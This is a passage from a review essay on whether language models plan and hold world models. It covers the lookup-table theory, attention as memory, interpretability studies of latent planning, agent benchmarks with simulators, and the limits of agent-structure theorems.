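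If so, a model that fails at a problem should usually try another ready-made strategy, and only rarely use the details of its failure to devise a new one. When it misbehaves, it should do so opportunistically, without a larger plan. The proponent reports only informal observations of both patterns. The account would be good news for safety, since training could in principle check the circuits one by one. The proponent guesses that a model with a trillion parameters has fewer than a quadrillion circuits. The proponent still leans 55 to 45 towards the view that language models are agents.

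*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a draft essay, claims that a language model succeeds at a task exactly when its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Its example is "chmess", or chess with slightly altered rules. Someone who plays chess well will play chmess almost as well, but a language model should be much worse at chmess than at chess. The essay uses the same idea to explain why models fail at tasks that take people a long time. Suppose one sub-task in 100 is too unusual for the model. A task with ten sub-tasks then has a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of these, and a task with 100 has a 63 per cent chance.

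The robot that slips at random on 1 per cent of sub-goals can succeed on a second attempt, but a model that lacks the right circuit for a task would fail at it every time. The model's worst-case failure rate would therefore be 100 per cent, however low its average rate.

The essay makes an important exception for rare tasks that a model can do by breaking them into common ones. This makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any task consists of familiar steps at some level of detail. Choosing the right steps and putting them in order is also much of what a planner does.

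### Memory between tokens

The critics mainly disputed the claim that a model can carry very little information from one token to the next. The proponent had estimated that a token carries about ten bits, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can carry at most 17. If each step received only the previous token, any plan passed between steps would have to fit within that limit.

But a language model also has attention, which lets the computation at one position read the activations at earlier positions. In GPT-3, the activations at each position and layer are a list of 12,288 numbers, or about 200,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The network certainly doesn't use all of that capacity, but attention can still pass much more than ten bits between positions. If the network forms a plan in an early layer, the computation at every later position can use it, even if the plan never appears in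 the text.

This kind of memory is limited because a layer can read only what lower layers have computed. Information that travels by attention has to move up through the network, and it reaches the top after about 100 steps in sequence. It can then return to the bottom only through a written token. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore carry out a very long computation, but it has to put some of the intermediate results into words.

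Other respondents questioned whether a system made of shallow parts must itself be shallow. They pointed out that simple logic gates can be combined into any program, and that people also rely on habits and have limited short-term memory. The proponent accepted that long written reasoning complicates the argument. The theorems in the earlier sections don't separate written reasoning from the rest of the model's computation, because they treat the whole process that leads to an action as the policy, including any text the model writes to itself.

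### Planned words and intermediate steps

Researchers can test for planning inside a model by examining its internal representations before it writes a word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

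In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model completes the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen found activation patterns for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these patterns off made "an" less likely. Making them five times stronger often corrected models that had chosen the wrong article.

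Planning over a whole line of verse was much weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the patterns for a rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan piecemeal, in the cases where planning most reduces their training loss. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that planning depended on the task. Networks trained on an artificial grammar prepared only the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths prepared much further ahead.

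A model can also hold information about a future word without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on the activations of three families of models at the line break in a couplet. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the coming rhyme well. Ma and Rui then replaced these activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when producing the rhyming word, so they can rhyme without a plan stored at the line break.

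The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to write that word later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the pattern for "fight" was active, and the model finished with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped that pattern for "light", the model wrote "morning light". The swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it, as backward planning requires.

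The same method reveals intermediate steps in reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model activates the pattern for "spider" before answering 8. If the researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answers 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together, which would not happen if the model used a table with a separate entry for each question. But across all the concepts and questions in that test, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

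Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, recognised sentiment and found facts in passages, but its multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. This result fits both readings, since special-purpose circuits could do most of what the model does, while a small shared store of concepts makes the rest possible.

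A model can also hold the same fact in more than one place. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Separate copies of the same fact are hard to reconcile with the single, tidy world-model component that Wentworth hoped for, though the theorems that recover transition probabilities would allow them.

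None of this meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. Choosing a rhyme in advance requires a target and some way of working towards it, but it doesn't require comparing alternatives by their predicted consequences. The evidence also comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. Within the Qwen-3 family, planning increased with size, as defenders of agent-structure theorems would expect, so planning may be more common in today's largest models.

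### World knowledge in use

A model may have learned how the world works and still use that knowledge badly. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this alongside their theorem about partial models. They had a pre-trained language model predict what would happen when a simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks around a table. A separate search program used these predictions to look for a sequence of moves that brought the blocks together. In one version the search could consider any move, while in the other the language model first proposed a short list of moves that were possible.

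With three blocks and a limit of four simulated attempts, the search over all moves never found a rewarding state. The search over the model's short list of moves found one after 2.75 attempts on average, and the robot finished the task in five steps. When the researchers supplied a perfect list of possible moves, the robot finished in two steps. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 with the model's short list and −0.84 without it.

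The language model therefore contained enough information to be useful, provided that the search program gave it the right queries. However, each average covers only four runs, and some of the gain may have come from rules that the researchers wrote into the prompt, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The experiment also does not show whether a language model plans, because the search program did the planning.

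Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left the planning to the language models in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They gave nine models four kinds of task, including Sokoban and crossing a frozen lake without falling in. Before making a real move, a model could try it in an exact copy of the environment, which served as a perfect world model.

| Model | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Tasks in which the model used it |
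|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and only slightly. Forcing the models to simulate every move made results worse still. Qian and colleagues found that models often simulated again and again without settling on a plan. Success was lowest where models made the most simulations, although this may be partly because they simulated more on hard tasks.

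These results are evidence about planning more than about world models. GPT-5 solved only 14 per cent of the Sokoban levels even with an exact copy of each level, which a simple search program could use to look for a solution. On the lookup-table reading, the models lack a general search process that can take predictions from an unfamiliar source and return a plan. The other reading is that nobody had trained them to use this tool. Qian and colleagues favour training as a remedy, but GPT-5's results also give some support to the idea that stronger models would do better. Its success rose from 6 to 14 per cent in Sokoban and from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake.

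Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost, and the strongest models of late 2026 are all newer than GPT-5, so these figures do not show the limit of what language models can do now. The more recent *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a language model to predict how an environment will respond produces better agents, whether the predictor is a separate simulator or part of the agent itself. If so, the world models that agents get from ordinary training can still be improved.

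A weaker test, in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026), used FLUX, a two-player game invented for the paper in which players double or halve numbers in a row. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 11 per cent of games against an opponent described as a world-model agent, and lost 79 per cent. That description can mislead, because although the opponent had trained in a simulator of the game, it played using a lookup table of values for about 3,000 positions in each role.

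### Depth and failure rate for a language-model agent

The error bounds might show how much of a world model a language-model agent must have, if someone could measure its goal depth and failure rate. Evaluations of such agents usually report neither.

Evaluators often describe a task by how long it would take a person, which is a poor guide to its goal depth. For example, repairing a program so that all its tests pass has a depth of 1 in the formal language of Richens and colleagues, because "the tests eventually pass" is a single sub-goal. The depth is the same whether the repair takes five minutes or a week, and their bound gives no information at that depth. By contrast, pressing a lift button 25 times and getting the lift at most 12 times has a depth of 51, though it takes only a few minutes.

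The repair would have a greater depth if its stages were listed separately, such as reproducing the fault, finding the cause and changing the code, but the number would depend on how finely the observer divided the work. The list also wouldn't add the repetition that makes the diagnostic goals informative. Those goals repeat the same action in the same state many times, while a week of programming contains thousands of actions but few exact repetitions. Success at long projects may well require a good model of how software behaves, but these theorems don't establish that.

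The failure rate is also hard to measure, because for most real tasks nobody knows how well the best possible policy would do. A success rate still sets an upper limit, so an agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts at a task has a failure rate of at most 0.2 on that task. An 80 per cent score on a benchmark of 100 different tasks does not set this limit for each task, because the agent may always succeed at 80 of them and never at the other 20. Language models usually sample their words at random, so the relevant worst-case theorem is the one for random choices, which guarantees nothing at a failure rate of 0.5 or more.

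Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a measurement in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They placed GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in mazes that it could see in full as text, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. It made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that it had memorised particular layouts.

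In one maze, the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach the goal, which is a task of depth 3. It succeeded in all 100 attempts, so its measured failure rate was 0. In mazes with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in time in 76 per cent of attempts. A perfect policy would always reach the goal in time, so the model's failure rate was about 0.24. Adding a useless key to one route raised the failure rate to about 0.29, even though a slightly larger share of the model's individual moves were optimal. Accuracy on single moves is therefore a poor substitute for the failure rate.

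A depth of 3 is too shallow for the bound to limit an arbitrary probability. But in these mazes a move either always works or never does. An observer who knew this could test each transition with a single either-or goal, because a deterministic agent with any failure rate below 1 must choose the possible alternative over the impossible one. Arghal and colleagues used probes instead of such goals, and found a coarse map in the activations, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

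No one appears to have published a test of a language model with the diagnostic goals. Asking the questions would be easy, since a binary search needs only about 10,000 of them for a small environment. Deciding how the model should learn the probabilities is harder. If the prompt lists them, the model can work out the better bet by arithmetic, and the observer recovers only what was in the prompt. If the model has to explore first, the result depends on how much it explores and how well it keeps count. Questions about the everyday world would test what the model learned in training, but the observer would often have no true probabilities to compare with the answers.

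### Outside the laboratory

Even with a complete set of measurements, the theorem of Richens and colleagues would not apply to an agent using a computer. The theorem assumes a finite environment. A computer with eight gigabytes of memory is finite, but it has about 2 to the power of 69 billion possible states, so the agent will almost never encounter exactly the same one twice. An observer would have to group states, for example by treating all login pages as one state, and the probabilities would then depend on which pages the agent happened to visit.

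The agent also can't see some things that matter, such as the database behind a web page or a colleague editing another copy of a file. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible mazes partly because language-model agents, including the leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of a maze, often retracing their steps for no reason. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that most world models built for language models predict what an action will do but leave the agent to work out what situation it is in.

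Another assumption is that every state can be reached from every other, which lets the robot return to the lobby for its next try. An agent that has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file can't return to the earlier state. The transition probabilities also change when websites change their layout or other people respond to what the agent does, so there may be no single probability to recover.

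Some newer theorems relax one of these assumptions. Those of Cifuentes and Nayebi allow hidden states, and the causal theorems allow the environment to change, although in Richens and Everitt's version the agent knows what has changed. Lu and colleagues' approach, which looks for guarantees about individual transitions, may be the most practical for a deployed agent. They point out that success at a web task often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting an order. An engineer could rebuild that step in a test environment, measure how often it works, and set the agent goals that depend on it. This would show whether the agent understood the order form in the test environment, but the result could become outdated if the live form changed.
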